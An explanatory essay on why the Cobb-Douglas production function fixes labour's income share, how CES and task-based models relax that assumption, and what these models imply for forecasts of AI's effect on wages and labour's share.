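# Cobb-Douglas, unit elasticity and forecasts of AI's effect on labour's share of income

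## Why Cobb-Douglas keeps income shares constant

The mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published the Cobb-Douglas production function in 1928, and economists still use it widely for forecasting. It relates an economy's output to its capital and labour. Under competition, it implies that workers receive a constant fraction of income, however much capital the economy accumulates and however good its technology becomes. One of the main questions about artificial intelligence is whether it will shift income from workers to the owners of machines, software and data. A forecaster who uses Cobb-Douglas assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that it will not.

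The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* defines the labour share as the percentage of economic output that goes to workers as compensation, which includes benefits as well as wages. If workers receive 60 billion dollars of a country's 100 billion dollars of annual output, the labour share is 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent is the capital share, which in most data includes business profits along with rent and interest.

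### The derivation

Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes a production function as the maximum output that each combination of inputs can yield with a given technology. The Cobb-Douglas version is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. A higher A means more output from the same inputs. The exponent α is between zero and one. One percent more capital raises output by about α percent, and one percent more labour raises it by about 1−α percent.

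To get from output to income, we need to know what each input earns. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work when nothing else changes. Suppose an extra hour adds 50 dollars to output and the going wage is 40. Firms can gain by offering more than 40, so they bid the wage up until it equals the marginal product of 50. No firm will pay 60, because it would lose 10 dollars on every hour. Trammell and Korinek (2020) make the same argument in *Economic growth under transformative AI* for capital, which earns its own marginal product.

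The price of capital in this argument is the rental rate, the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. A firm that owns its machines bears this cost too, even though it pays no rent. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 dollars and wears out at 20 percent a year, the price of such machines is falling by 10 percent a year, and the owner could earn 5 percent by investing the money elsewhere. Using the machine for a year then costs about 350 dollars before taxes. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, apply the same concept to AI capital, which they treat as a bundle of software, data and computing power.

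The rest is a few lines of calculus. The marginal product of labour is the derivative of output with respect to labour:

∂Y/∂L = (1−α) A K^α L^(−α) = (1−α) Y/L

Competition makes the wage w equal to this, so w = (1−α) Y/L. Multiply both sides by L and divide by Y:

wL/Y = 1−α

The left-hand side is the labour share, and K, L and A have all dropped out of the right-hand side. The same steps for capital give a rental rate r = αY/K and a capital share rK/Y = α.

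If α is 0.4, labour gets 60 percent of income however many machines there are. Better machines don't change the shares either. If every machine starts doing the work of two, 2K replaces K in the formula. Since (2K)^α equals 2^α K^α, this has the same effect as multiplying A by 2^α, and A doesn't affect the shares. Trammell and Korinek write the function with separate terms for technology that improves capital and technology that improves labour, and the shares still equal the exponents.

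### Why spending on each input stays in proportion

Dividing the wage by the rental rate gives w/r = ((1−α)/α)(K/L), so when capital per worker doubles, wages double relative to the cost of capital. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise one percent relative to the cost of capital. For Cobb-Douglas it is always one.

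Suppose capital becomes one percent cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using one percent more of it per worker. The two changes offset each other, so spending on capital relative to labour stays the same (0.99 × 1.01 is very nearly 1). Joel Prakken, a macroeconomic forecaster, explains the constancy of labour's share this way in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026).

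The elasticity depends on more than the technical properties of machines. John Hicks, who introduced the concept in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), listed several ways an economy substitutes one input for another. Buyers shift towards goods that use a lot of the cheaper input. Firms adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable. Inventors look for new methods that use less of whatever has become expensive. An economy's σ can therefore differ from the σ of any firm in it, and it can change as inventors find new methods.

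### When the elasticity is not one

There is no theoretical reason for σ to equal one; Miller calls its value a purely empirical question. To ask what happens at other values, economists use the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, in a paper whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces. It looks like this:

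Y = A [a K^ρ + (1−a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

As σ approaches one, the CES production function becomes Cobb-Douglas, with a in place of α. At any other value of σ, a is only a weight, and the capital share also depends on the amounts of capital and labour.

The shares come out of the same argument as before. Each input earns its marginal product, and the ratio of the two marginal products is r/w = (a/(1−a)) (K/L)^(ρ−1). Multiply by K/L to turn prices into payments, and write s_K and s_L for the capital and labour shares:

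s_K/s_L = (a/(1−a)) (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

That is the formula to use for a change in the amount of capital per worker. For a change in relative prices there is a second version. Firms choose K/L in proportion to (w/r)^σ, and substituting this in gives

s_K/s_L is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1)

At σ = 1 both exponents are zero, anything raised to the power zero is one, and the ratio of the shares is constant.

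When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, capital and labour are gross complements. An input that becomes cheaper or more plentiful then loses income share, because its price falls proportionally more than its use rises. When σ is above one, the two are gross substitutes, and such an input gains share. Trammell and Korinek illustrate both cases with consumer goods. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was much scarcer. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

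Suppose an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines produces 100 units of output, of which workers receive 60. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is then 40/60, or two-thirds. Now suppose the number of machines doubles and nothing else changes. If σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves the ratio to one-third, and labour's share rises to 75 percent. If σ = 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so the ratio rises by a factor of about 1.26, and labour's share falls to about 54 percent.

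| | Output per worker | Wage | Rental rate per machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 75% |
| After, σ = 1 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 60% |
| After, σ = 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 54% |

The wage goes up in every row, by 56 percent, 32 percent and 22 percent. It goes up least where output goes up most.

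Halving capital's relative price changes the labour share by a different amount than doubling its quantity does, except at σ = 1, where neither changes it. With w/r doubled, the second formula gives a labour share of about 68 percent for σ = 0.5 and about 51 percent for σ = 1.5. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they start from the amount of capital or from its price.

The word "complements" is also ambiguous. Trammell and Korinek at one point use it for inputs that raise each other's marginal products. In that sense, capital and labour are complements in every "after" row of the table, including the last, where they are gross substitutes. In that row, more capital raised the wage but lowered the labour share.

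### What the result depends on

In *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, De La Grandville and Solow (2016) state the general rule linking σ to income shares, assuming two inputs, constant returns to scale and cost-minimising firms. The Cobb-Douglas result relies on similar assumptions, each of which contributes to it.

Competition makes the wage equal to the marginal product. If firms have enough market power to charge more than their costs, some income is profit and labour gets less than 1−α.

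Under constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles output, so the exponents add up to one. Paying each input its marginal product then uses up all of output. If the exponents were 0.4 and 0.7, those payments would come to 110 percent of output.

The algebra proves that K, L and A have no effect on the labour share, but it gives no reason for α to stay constant. If automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5, labour's share drops from 60 to 50 percent even though σ still equals one. Doubling the number of machines or halving their price changes K or r, which doesn't affect labour's share. But machines that can take over work only people could do before may change α, and labour's share would change with it.

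A Cobb-Douglas model with more than two inputs does not guarantee a constant labour share, because the unit elasticity may not apply to every pair of inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a model with three inputs: physical capital, labour and AI capital. A Cobb-Douglas function combines physical capital with a composite of the other two, so physical capital always receives a share α of income. Within the composite, labour and AI capital combine through a CES function with an elasticity of 2 in the baseline, so labour's part of the remaining 1−α shrinks as AI capital grows.

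Finally, all of this assumes that one function can describe a whole economy. Miller, surveying the theory, reports that the conditions for combining many different firms into a single production function are so strict that no real economy meets them. Solow, who did more than anyone to popularise such functions, wrote in 1957 that taking them seriously requires "something more than the usual 'willing suspension of disbelief'". Constant shares are best read as a property of a model that may or may not fit the data.

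### Wages, jobs and inequality under a constant share

The average wage equals labour's share times output per worker, so when the share is constant, wages rise or fall in proportion to output per worker. Hicks distinguished labour's relative share (its proportion of national income) from its absolute share (workers' real income). The two can move in opposite directions. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates two effects of a falling labour share on wages for a set of countries, a direct loss and an indirect gain from higher output. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI capital lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour is above one, but it lowers the wage only when that elasticity exceeds 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is a third, more AI capital lowers labour's share but raises the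 wage at elasticities between one and three.

Employment can fall without changing labour's share of income. In the earlier example of 100 workers and 100 machines, with σ = 1, if half the workers stop working, output falls by about a third and the wage of those who remain rises by 32 percent. Labour still receives 60 percent of income, now divided among 50 people.

The labour share also doesn't measure how labour income is distributed among workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a highly paid chief executive and a low-wage worker, whose compensation both counts as labour income. If AI doubled the pay of some professionals and cut that of others by the same total amount, the share would not change. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore treats greater income inequality, job displacement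 and a higher capital share as separate elements of its scenarios.

Labour's share can stay constant even during explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a more technical version of their survey, describe an economy in which machines build more machines with no human help, while consumer goods still come from a Cobb-Douglas combination of machines and people. The stock of machines grows exponentially, or faster if the machines keep improving. Consumption grows at α times the growth rate of the machine stock, and labour's share of the income from consumer goods stays at 1−α. They call this an edge case and set it aside because it depends so heavily on σ being exactly one in the consumer sector. That seems right as a judgement about likelihood, but the case shows that a constant share does not by itself imply that AI has had a small effect.

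### Why the constant share is not a forecast

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses a Cobb-Douglas function to estimate how policy changes affect the economy's long-run capacity. In its analysis of the 2025 reconciliation act, CBO (2026) set α to 0.4, based on capital's historical average share of income. Growth in potential output is then roughly the growth of technology, plus 0.4 times the growth of capital, plus 0.6 times the growth of hours worked.

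Suppose an AI investment boom makes capital grow by an extra 10 percent in a year. In this equation, potential output grows by an extra 4 percent and labour's share of income stays at 60 percent. The share would stay at 60 percent even if capital grew by an extra 1,000 percent, because it was set at the start from the historical record and doesn't depend on K, L or A. CBO uses the equation to project output, so this is no criticism of its work, but anyone who presents the model's 60 percent as a prediction about AI is reporting an assumption. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) make the same point about technology in general in *AI and jobs*: the Cobb-Douglas framework excludes "by construction" the possibility that technological change favours capital at labour's expense.

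According to Border's *On the Cobb–Douglas Production Function* (2004), Cobb and Douglas chose the function to account for a nearly constant labour share. Douglas had seen figures showing that labour's share of output stayed near 74 percent from 1909 to 1918 even though the ratio of capital to labour changed. He asked Cobb whether any formula would account for that, and they settled on exponents of one-quarter for capital and three-quarters for labour.

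Border also proves that, under competition, only Cobb-Douglas keeps income shares constant at every combination of capital and labour. If capital always earns the fraction α of output, and its rental rate is its marginal product, then (∂Y/∂K)/Y = α/K. The left-hand side is the derivative of ln Y with respect to K, so ln Y must equal α ln K plus something that depends only on labour. The same reasoning for labour gives (1−α) ln L plus something that depends only on capital. Combining these and taking exponentials gives Y = A K^α L^(1−α). Under competition, assuming constant shares is therefore equivalent to assuming Cobb-Douglas.

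The function's long record of fitting the data well is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Output equals wages plus payments to capital as a matter of bookkeeping. Miller shows that if the two shares happen to be steady, a little calculus turns this identity into something that looks just like a Cobb-Douglas function, with no assumption about competition or technology. In 1974, the economist Anwar Shaikh invented data that spelled out the word HUMBUG when he plotted output per worker against capital per worker, gave them a realistic capital share, and found that Cobb-Douglas fitted them almost perfectly. So a good fit over some period mostly restates the fact that shares were steady over that period. It doesn't show whether they will stay steady, which is what we need to forecast.

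A forecast that allows labour's share to rise or fall must let at least one thing vary that Cobb-Douglas holds constant. Prakken, for example, expects AI agents to be near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations and so to push the overall elasticity above one, at which point falling AI prices lower labour's share. His claim about agents is disputable, but evidence could help settle it. Miller saw no strong reason to give up Cobb-Douglas for projecting output and income shares under existing policies, but he judged it too restrictive for studying policies that change the returns to capital and labour, such as taxes on either. Forecasting AI's effect on labour's share seems closer to the second use, because the relative return to capital and labour is in question.

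## The case for keeping Cobb-Douglas as the default

Constant income shares are an assumption, but a forecaster can still think it the best one available. Over much of the twentieth century, capital per worker grew several-fold in the rich countries while labour's share moved little. Defenders of Cobb-Douglas argue that anyone who forecasts that AI will change labour's share needs a specific reason. They also have theories of how a whole economy could fit Cobb-Douglas even if no single firm does.

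### The 1928 estimate

In *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Douglas (1967) recalled starting from quantities, whereas Border says the function began with the steady labour share. Douglas had plotted output, employment and fixed capital in US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. The output line lay between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way from labour to capital. Cobb suggested a formula, and a least-squares regression put labour's exponent at about 0.75. Capital got the remaining 0.25 because they had assumed constant returns to scale. The regression was new, but Biddle (2012) credits the function itself to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

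The Cobb-Douglas function fit the data well. Between 1899 and 1920, employment rose by 93 percent and capital by 307 percent. With exponents of 0.75 on labour and 0.25 on capital, output should have risen by about 133 percent, and it rose by 131 percent.

Douglas then compared the exponent with labour's share of income in manufacturing, which the National Bureau of Economic Research had estimated at 74 percent. The regression had used no data on wages or profits, so the match looked like evidence that competition pays workers their marginal product. Over the next two decades, Douglas and his collaborators repeated the exercise on about 3,500 observations from the United States and elsewhere. Labour's exponent settled near 0.65, and the Bureau meanwhile revised its estimate of labour's share down to about 65 percent.

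The original estimate is fragile, though. Cobb and Douglas's 1928 regression left out technical progress. Felipe and Adams (2005), in *"A Theory of Production": The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*, reran it on the same data with a steady time trend to represent that progress, and capital's exponent fell from 0.23 to −0.53. Taken literally, this means more capital would reduce output, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Without the trend and the last two years of data, labour's exponent was 1.09 and capital's was 0.08.

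### Steady shares and slow substitution

Better evidence, covering whole economies, came later. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities that a theory of growth should explain. Output per worker and capital per worker keep rising, while the ratio of capital to output, the rate of return on capital and the division of income between labour and capital stay roughly constant. The income shares were never perfectly constant, and Miller notes large movements within individual industries, but constant shares described the US economy as a whole fairly well after the Second World War.

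If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) were 0.5 and nothing else changed, a fourfold rise in capital per worker would raise labour's share from 60 percent to about 86 percent. Labour's share did not rise like that, so either σ is close to one or something offset the effect.

Most direct estimates put σ below one. Defenders of Cobb-Douglas usually answer that these estimates reflect what firms can do within a few years. A factory built for 200 workers needs roughly 200 workers whatever happens to wages. Over decades its owner can scrap it and build one that needs 50. If they are right, Cobb-Douglas is a safer assumption for 2060 than for 2030, but most AI forecasts look only a few years ahead. Miller doubts that Cobb-Douglas holds even in the long run, citing a survey by Robert Chirinko in which studies designed to measure long-run substitution still mostly found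 elasticities well below one.

### Deriving the function from rigid techniques

Two derivations offer a reason why the long-run elasticity of substitution should be exactly one, rather than 0.8 or 1.3. Both rely on the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of cases above some level falls as a fixed power of that level. Economists often use it to describe large fortunes.

Hendrik Houthakker published the earlier derivation in 1955. In his model, many small plants each need fixed amounts of labour and rented equipment per unit of output, and none can substitute one for the other. A plant shuts if its revenue doesn't cover its costs. When wages rise, the plants that use a lot of labour close, so the economy shifts towards equipment even though no plant has changed its methods.

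Suppose capacity is spread evenly over all combinations of labour and equipment requirements, which means productivities follow a Pareto distribution. If the rental price of equipment halves, twice as much capacity becomes profitable and output doubles. Equipment use quadruples because the newly profitable plants are equipment-heavy. At half the price, spending on equipment doubles, as output does, so its share of revenue stays at one-third. Labour also gets a third, and the last third goes to the owners of the plants. Houthakker's aggregate function is Cobb-Douglas in labour and equipment, but doubling both does not double output because the set of plants is fixed.

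Charles Jones's version, from 2005, replaces plants with ideas. A technique is a pair of numbers: output per machine, b, and output per worker, a. Researchers have discovered N techniques, and the two numbers follow independent Pareto distributions, so that a fraction b^(−p) of techniques exceed any given b and a fraction a^(−q) exceed any given a. The number of techniques that beat both is then about N b^(−p) a^(−q). The best available techniques are those where this number is around one:

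b^p a^q = N

A firm that uses its machines and workers fully has Y = bK = aL. Substituting b = Y/K and a = Y/L gives

Y = N^(1/(p+q)) K^(p/(p+q)) L^(q/(p+q))

This is Cobb-Douglas, with α = p/(p+q). A firm that has installed a technique can't substitute between capital and labour, so σ is zero in the short run. Jones also allows techniques with some flexibility, as long as their σ is below one. Once firms can choose again from all the techniques researchers have discovered, σ is one.

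CBO's α of 0.4 follows if p is 2 and q is 3. A quarter of the techniques that reach any given output per machine then reach twice that level, and an eighth of those that reach any given output per worker reach twice that level. If AI helps researchers discover many more techniques of the same kinds, N and output rise and the shares don't change. But if AI makes techniques with very high output per worker easier to find, so that a quarter of them reach each doubling instead of an eighth, q falls to 2, α rises to 0.5, and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent. So AI could change the exponents even if the best theoretical argument for Cobb-Douglas is right.

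The result also depends on how the two productivities are distributed. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, dropped the assumption that they are independent and obtained a wider family of functions that includes Cobb-Douglas and CES as special cases. If the fraction of techniques above b is e^(−b) and the fraction above a is e^(−a), exceptional techniques are much rarer than under Pareto distributions, and the same steps lead to a CES function with σ = 0.5, even in the long run. Jones gives reasons for expecting Pareto distributions, which appear in data on patents and incomes, but nobody has observed the full set of techniques firms could choose from.

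### Steady shares at any elasticity

The historical record has another explanation, in which σ can take almost any value. Suppose technical change is labour-augmenting, meaning that it works like an increase in the number of workers. If A_L is the effectiveness of each worker, the CES formula for the ratio of capital's share to labour's becomes

s_K/s_L = (a/(1−a)) (K/(A_L L))^((σ−1)/σ)

where a is again the CES weight. What matters now is machines per unit of effective labour. Let workers become 2 percent more effective each year and let machines per worker also grow by 2 percent a year. After 35 years both have doubled, their ratio hasn't moved, and labour still gets 60 percent, whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

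Machines and effective labour grow at the same rate because, when machines lag behind, each one yields more output, so a given rate of saving expands the stock of machines faster until it catches up. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that steady growth, with capital and output rising at the same constant rate, requires labour-augmenting technical change. Cobb-Douglas is only a partial exception. Under it, any kind of technical change is compatible with steady growth, because an improvement in machines is mathematically equivalent to some improvement in workers.

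Kaldor's facts therefore don't identify σ. Defenders of Cobb-Douglas reasonably reply that progress hasn't looked purely labour-augmenting. Computers and machine tools have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods, which suggests that technology has been improving capital as well. In a 2003 paper, Jones took this as a reason to think that production is Cobb-Douglas in the long run. Daron Acemoglu argued in the same year that improvements in capital can shift labour's share to a new level and still leave it stable in the long run, provided that labour-augmenting progress eventually dominates.

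These two explanations of the same history lead to different forecasts for AI. If shares were steady because σ is one, a technology that makes every machine twice as effective will leave them unchanged. If they were steady because machines kept pace with effective labour, then until the stock of machines adjusts, the same technology will move labour's share from 60 percent to 75 percent if σ is 0.5, or to 54 percent if σ is 1.5.

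### The accounting-identity criticism

A more radical objection concerns bookkeeping, and Shaikh's HUMBUG data made it famous. Several economists raised it independently, starting with Henry Phelps Brown in 1957. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie have since developed it at length, and Felipe and Adams set out the algebra.

Output equals wages plus profits:

Y = wL + rK

Here r is just total profits divided by the capital stock, including any monopoly profit, so the equation holds in every economy by definition. Write s for labour's share and g for growth rates. Then

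g_Y = s g_w + (1−s) g_r + s g_L + (1−s) g_K

If s happens to be constant, and wages and the profit rate happen to grow steadily, the first two terms add up to a constant, g. Adding up growth over time gives

Y = B e^(gt) L^s K^(1−s)

If income shares are constant and wages and the profit rate grow steadily, the accounting identity that output equals wages plus profits can be rewritten as a Cobb-Douglas function with steady technical progress. When this function is fitted to the data, the exponents will match the income shares and sum to one. Douglas took that as support for competition and constant returns, but the algebra requires neither. If labour's share is 60 percent, wages grow by 2 percent a year and the profit rate is flat, the estimated "technical progress" will be 1.2 percent a year, which is 0.6 times wage growth.

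Franklin Fisher tested the idea in 1971 by simulating economies built to violate the conditions for an aggregate production function. According to Miller, Cobb-Douglas fitted the simulated data almost perfectly in every case. Fisher concluded that the steady labour share produced the good fit, not the reverse. When he, Solow and a third colleague ran similar experiments in 1977, the fit got substantially worse as the labour share became less steady. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter simulated firms that used inputs in fixed proportions and didn't maximise profits, and Cobb-Douglas still described the results very well.

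Solow had replied to Shaikh in 1974 that his own method was never meant to test whether an aggregate production function exists; it assumed one and used it to interpret the data. He also ran a direct regression on the HUMBUG numbers with a steady time trend, and the fit disappeared. If real data behaved like that, he remarked, nobody would be having the argument. But when Felipe and Adams added a trend to the 1928 data, they found that those data do behave rather like that, at least for capital's exponent. They attribute such failures to the straight-line trend, because wages and profit rates don't grow perfectly steadily. With a suitable function of time, the identity can always take the form of a production function.

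Another defence is practical. Cobb-Douglas may not describe the real economy, but Miller judged that it had produced reasonably accurate long-run forecasts, and that CES would not improve them much and would add an elasticity nobody can estimate reliably. This argument is persuasive for output. In the earlier example of doubling capital per worker, a forecaster who wrongly assumes σ = 1 gets output wrong by only a few percent, but can get labour's share wrong by 15 percentage points.

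### Who forecasts with it now

CBO projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, with a Solow-type growth model (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). The agency bases long-run productivity growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adjusts for policies or economic changes that depart from that history, such as AI. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO treated wider use of generative AI as a source of faster productivity growth, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agency expects this to make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that is a rise in A, which raises labour income and capital income by the same 1 percent.

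Cobb-Douglas is adequate for forecasting output, which is the headline figure. But a budget office also needs to know who receives the income, because the government taxes wages and profits differently. Miller wrote in 2008 that CBO used Cobb-Douglas for its medium-term outlook for income shares as well as for potential output. In *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model*, Shackleton (2018) wrote that the output projections help CBO keep its projections of labour and capital consistent with its projections of taxes on the income from each. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the revenue forecast could be wrong even if the output forecast is right.

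The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that estimates the effects of fiscal policy, has used Cobb-Douglas in its main simulation model and a different framework for AI. *Dynamic OLG Model* (2019) documents the main model, which takes α from the measured capital share of US GDP and keeps it fixed. Because α is fixed, the model cannot show a change in labour's share of output, but it can show how a tax change affects households that differ in age, wealth and earnings.

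For its AI forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model instead used a framework of Acemoglu's that starts from the tasks AI can do, and modelled adoption on earlier technologies. The forecast is again of output, with GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The group also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could cut federal deficits by 400 billion dollars over ten years. That estimate should be more sensitive to labour's share than the GDP figures are, for the same reason as at CBO.

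### Putting AGI into the function

Some authors use Cobb-Douglas to predict what happens to workers. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace both mental and physical labour, will drive wages to zero and concentrate income among its owners. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the equations.

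The simplest version of the model adds AGI to the capital stock:

Y = A (K + K_AGI)^α L^β

Stiefenhofer argues that firms will replace their workers, so L goes to zero, and the wage goes to zero with it. The paper's own formula for the wage is

w = β A (K + K_AGI)^α L^(β−1)

Because β is below one, the exponent on L is negative, and the wage rises without limit as L shrinks toward zero. With β = 0.6, cutting employment to a thousandth with everything else fixed multiplies the wage by about 16. Output falls by 98 percent, because production is impossible without people in this function. The few remaining workers still receive 60 percent of income.

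In another version AGI is a separate kind of labour:

Y = A K^α L₁^β₁ L₂^β₂

where L₁ is human labour and L₂ is AGI labour. Human workers now receive the fraction β₁ of income however much AGI there is, and more AGI raises their wages. Stiefenhofer gets human labour to disappear by letting β₁ go to zero. But β₁ *is* the human share, so this assumes the conclusion.

The paper then plots the human fraction of all labour income, which falls towards zero as AGI spreads because Stiefenhofer assumes that human wages decline exponentially with the amount of AGI. Wages derived from the production function would instead keep that fraction constant at β₁/(β₁+β₂). If both exponents were 0.3, people would receive half of all labour income whether there were a thousand AGI workers or a trillion.

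A Cobb-Douglas function can produce the outcome Stiefenhofer has in mind, if AGI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones and enter as a sum:

Y = A K^α (L₁ + L₂)^(1−α)

The human share is then (1−α) L₁/(L₁ + L₂). With α = 0.4 and nine AGI workers for every person, people receive 6 percent of income. The exponents are the same as in the original function, and the elasticity between capital and total labour is still one, but the elasticity between people and AI is now infinite.

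## The case that labour becomes the scarce input and its share rises

Many growth economists assume that production needs many different tasks and that more of one is a poor replacement for another. This is nearly the opposite of treating AI workers as perfect substitutes for human ones, but it also departs from the constant labour share of Cobb-Douglas. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, people spend a growing fraction of their income on the tasks that are still expensive. If those tasks need human workers, labour's share rises.

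The economist William Baumol described this process, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1800, while a factory worker produces many times more in an hour. Concert halls and schools have to raise pay to compete with factories for workers, so live music and teaching become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, they take up a growing share of total spending, and the economy's growth slows towards the rate at which productivity in these activities improves.

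### When one of two tasks becomes nearly free

Suppose production needs two tasks. Computers do the calculation and people do everything else, such as deciding what to calculate. Calculation takes 40 percent of spending and people receive 60 percent. The task elasticity, σ_T, measures how easily one task's output replaces another's. If σ_T is 0.5, the CES function becomes

Y = 1 / (0.4/C + 0.6/H)

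where C is the amount of calculation and H the amount of human work. Both start at one, so output is one.

If better computers raise C to 10, output rises to 1.56. The price of a calculation falls by about 98 percent, which more than outweighs the tenfold rise in use, so calculation's share of spending drops from 40 to 6 percent and people receive the other 94 percent. As calculation grows without limit, output approaches 1.67 and people's share approaches 100 percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same tenfold rise would have increased output to 2.51 and left calculation's share at 40 percent.

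Spending on real computers follows a similar pattern. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend many times more on housing, health care or even restaurant meals than on computers and software. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent despite enormous growth in computing power, as expected if σ_T is below one. But the share had risen from 3.7 percent during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. A likely reason is that firms were using computers for new tasks, which tends to raise computers' share.

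### A model with both substitution and complementarity

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, built a model that contains both effects. Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper per unit of output. If a worker costs 30 dollars an hour and processes ten invoices, each invoice costs 3 dollars. If a machine costs 8 dollars an hour and processes four, each invoice costs 2 dollars, so the firm uses the machine even though it is slower. Different tasks, however, are hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links because the scarcest ones limit output however abundant the others are.

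Jones and Tonetti set σ_T at 0.3, without a direct estimate of it. They argue that when wages rise, firms both shift towards the output of tasks that machines already do and hand more tasks to machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour reflect both responses, while σ_T covers only the first, so they treat those estimates as an upper limit on σ_T. The estimates they cite run from 0.3 to 0.7. Their own value was 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in the March version, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, cites 0.2.

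The choice matters a great deal for output. If a group of tasks accounts for a fraction s of all costs, making machines infinitely productive at them multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ_T/(1−σ_T))

Software is about 2 percent of US output, so infinite software would add less than 1 percent to output if σ_T is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of income. Output would then rise by about 19 percent if σ_T is 0.3, rise by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

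They report only output for this experiment, but the shares follow from the same assumptions. Cognitive workers used to receive a third of income and now receive nothing. If nothing else changes, the remaining workers and the owners of existing capital, who had a third each, now have half each. Labour's share has fallen from 67 to 50 percent, even though tasks are strong complements, because the income goes to whoever does the tasks that are still expensive, and machines already do some of those.

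### Two forces on labour's share

A simplified version of the model, from Jones and Tonetti's appendix, separates the two effects. Machines can do a fraction β of tasks, all equally well, and people do the rest. Write M for the number of machines times their productivity, and N for the number of workers times theirs. The ratio of capital's share to labour's is then

s_K/s_L = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ_T) × (M/N)^((σ_T−1)/σ_T)

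The first factor grows when machines take over more tasks. With σ_T below one, the second factor shrinks when machines become better or more numerous. Suppose σ_T is 0.5, machines do two-thirds of tasks, and M/N is 6. The ratio of machine income to labour income is then 4/6, so labour gets 60 percent of the total.

| | Tasks done by machines | M/N | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2/3 | 6 | 60% |
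| Better machines, same tasks | 2/3 | 24 | 86% |
| More tasks, same machines | 4/5 | 6 | 27% |
| Both | 4/5 | 24 | 60% |

In the last row, labour's share returns to its starting value even though σ_T is far from one. If σ_T were one, labour's share would equal the fraction of tasks that people still do, as in the main model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026).

### Measuring the two forces since 1950

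Jones and Tonetti then estimated how strong each force has been in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines took over or when, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks and estimate what fraction machines did in each decade. The estimated fraction rises from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

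In standard productivity data, output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share, grew by 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which should add about 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 points a year, provided that the tasks machines took over had at least average labour costs. That leaves roughly no growth to explain by people getting better at the tasks they kept, beyond the effect of education, which is already removed from the data. Yet total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't explain, rose by 1.2 percent a year, so better machines must account for it. Since capital received about 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did.

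Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had improved at this pace but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have been lost, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of the actual 42 percent. Improvements in machines alone would therefore have given workers almost all income, but automation offset this effect over the seven decades.

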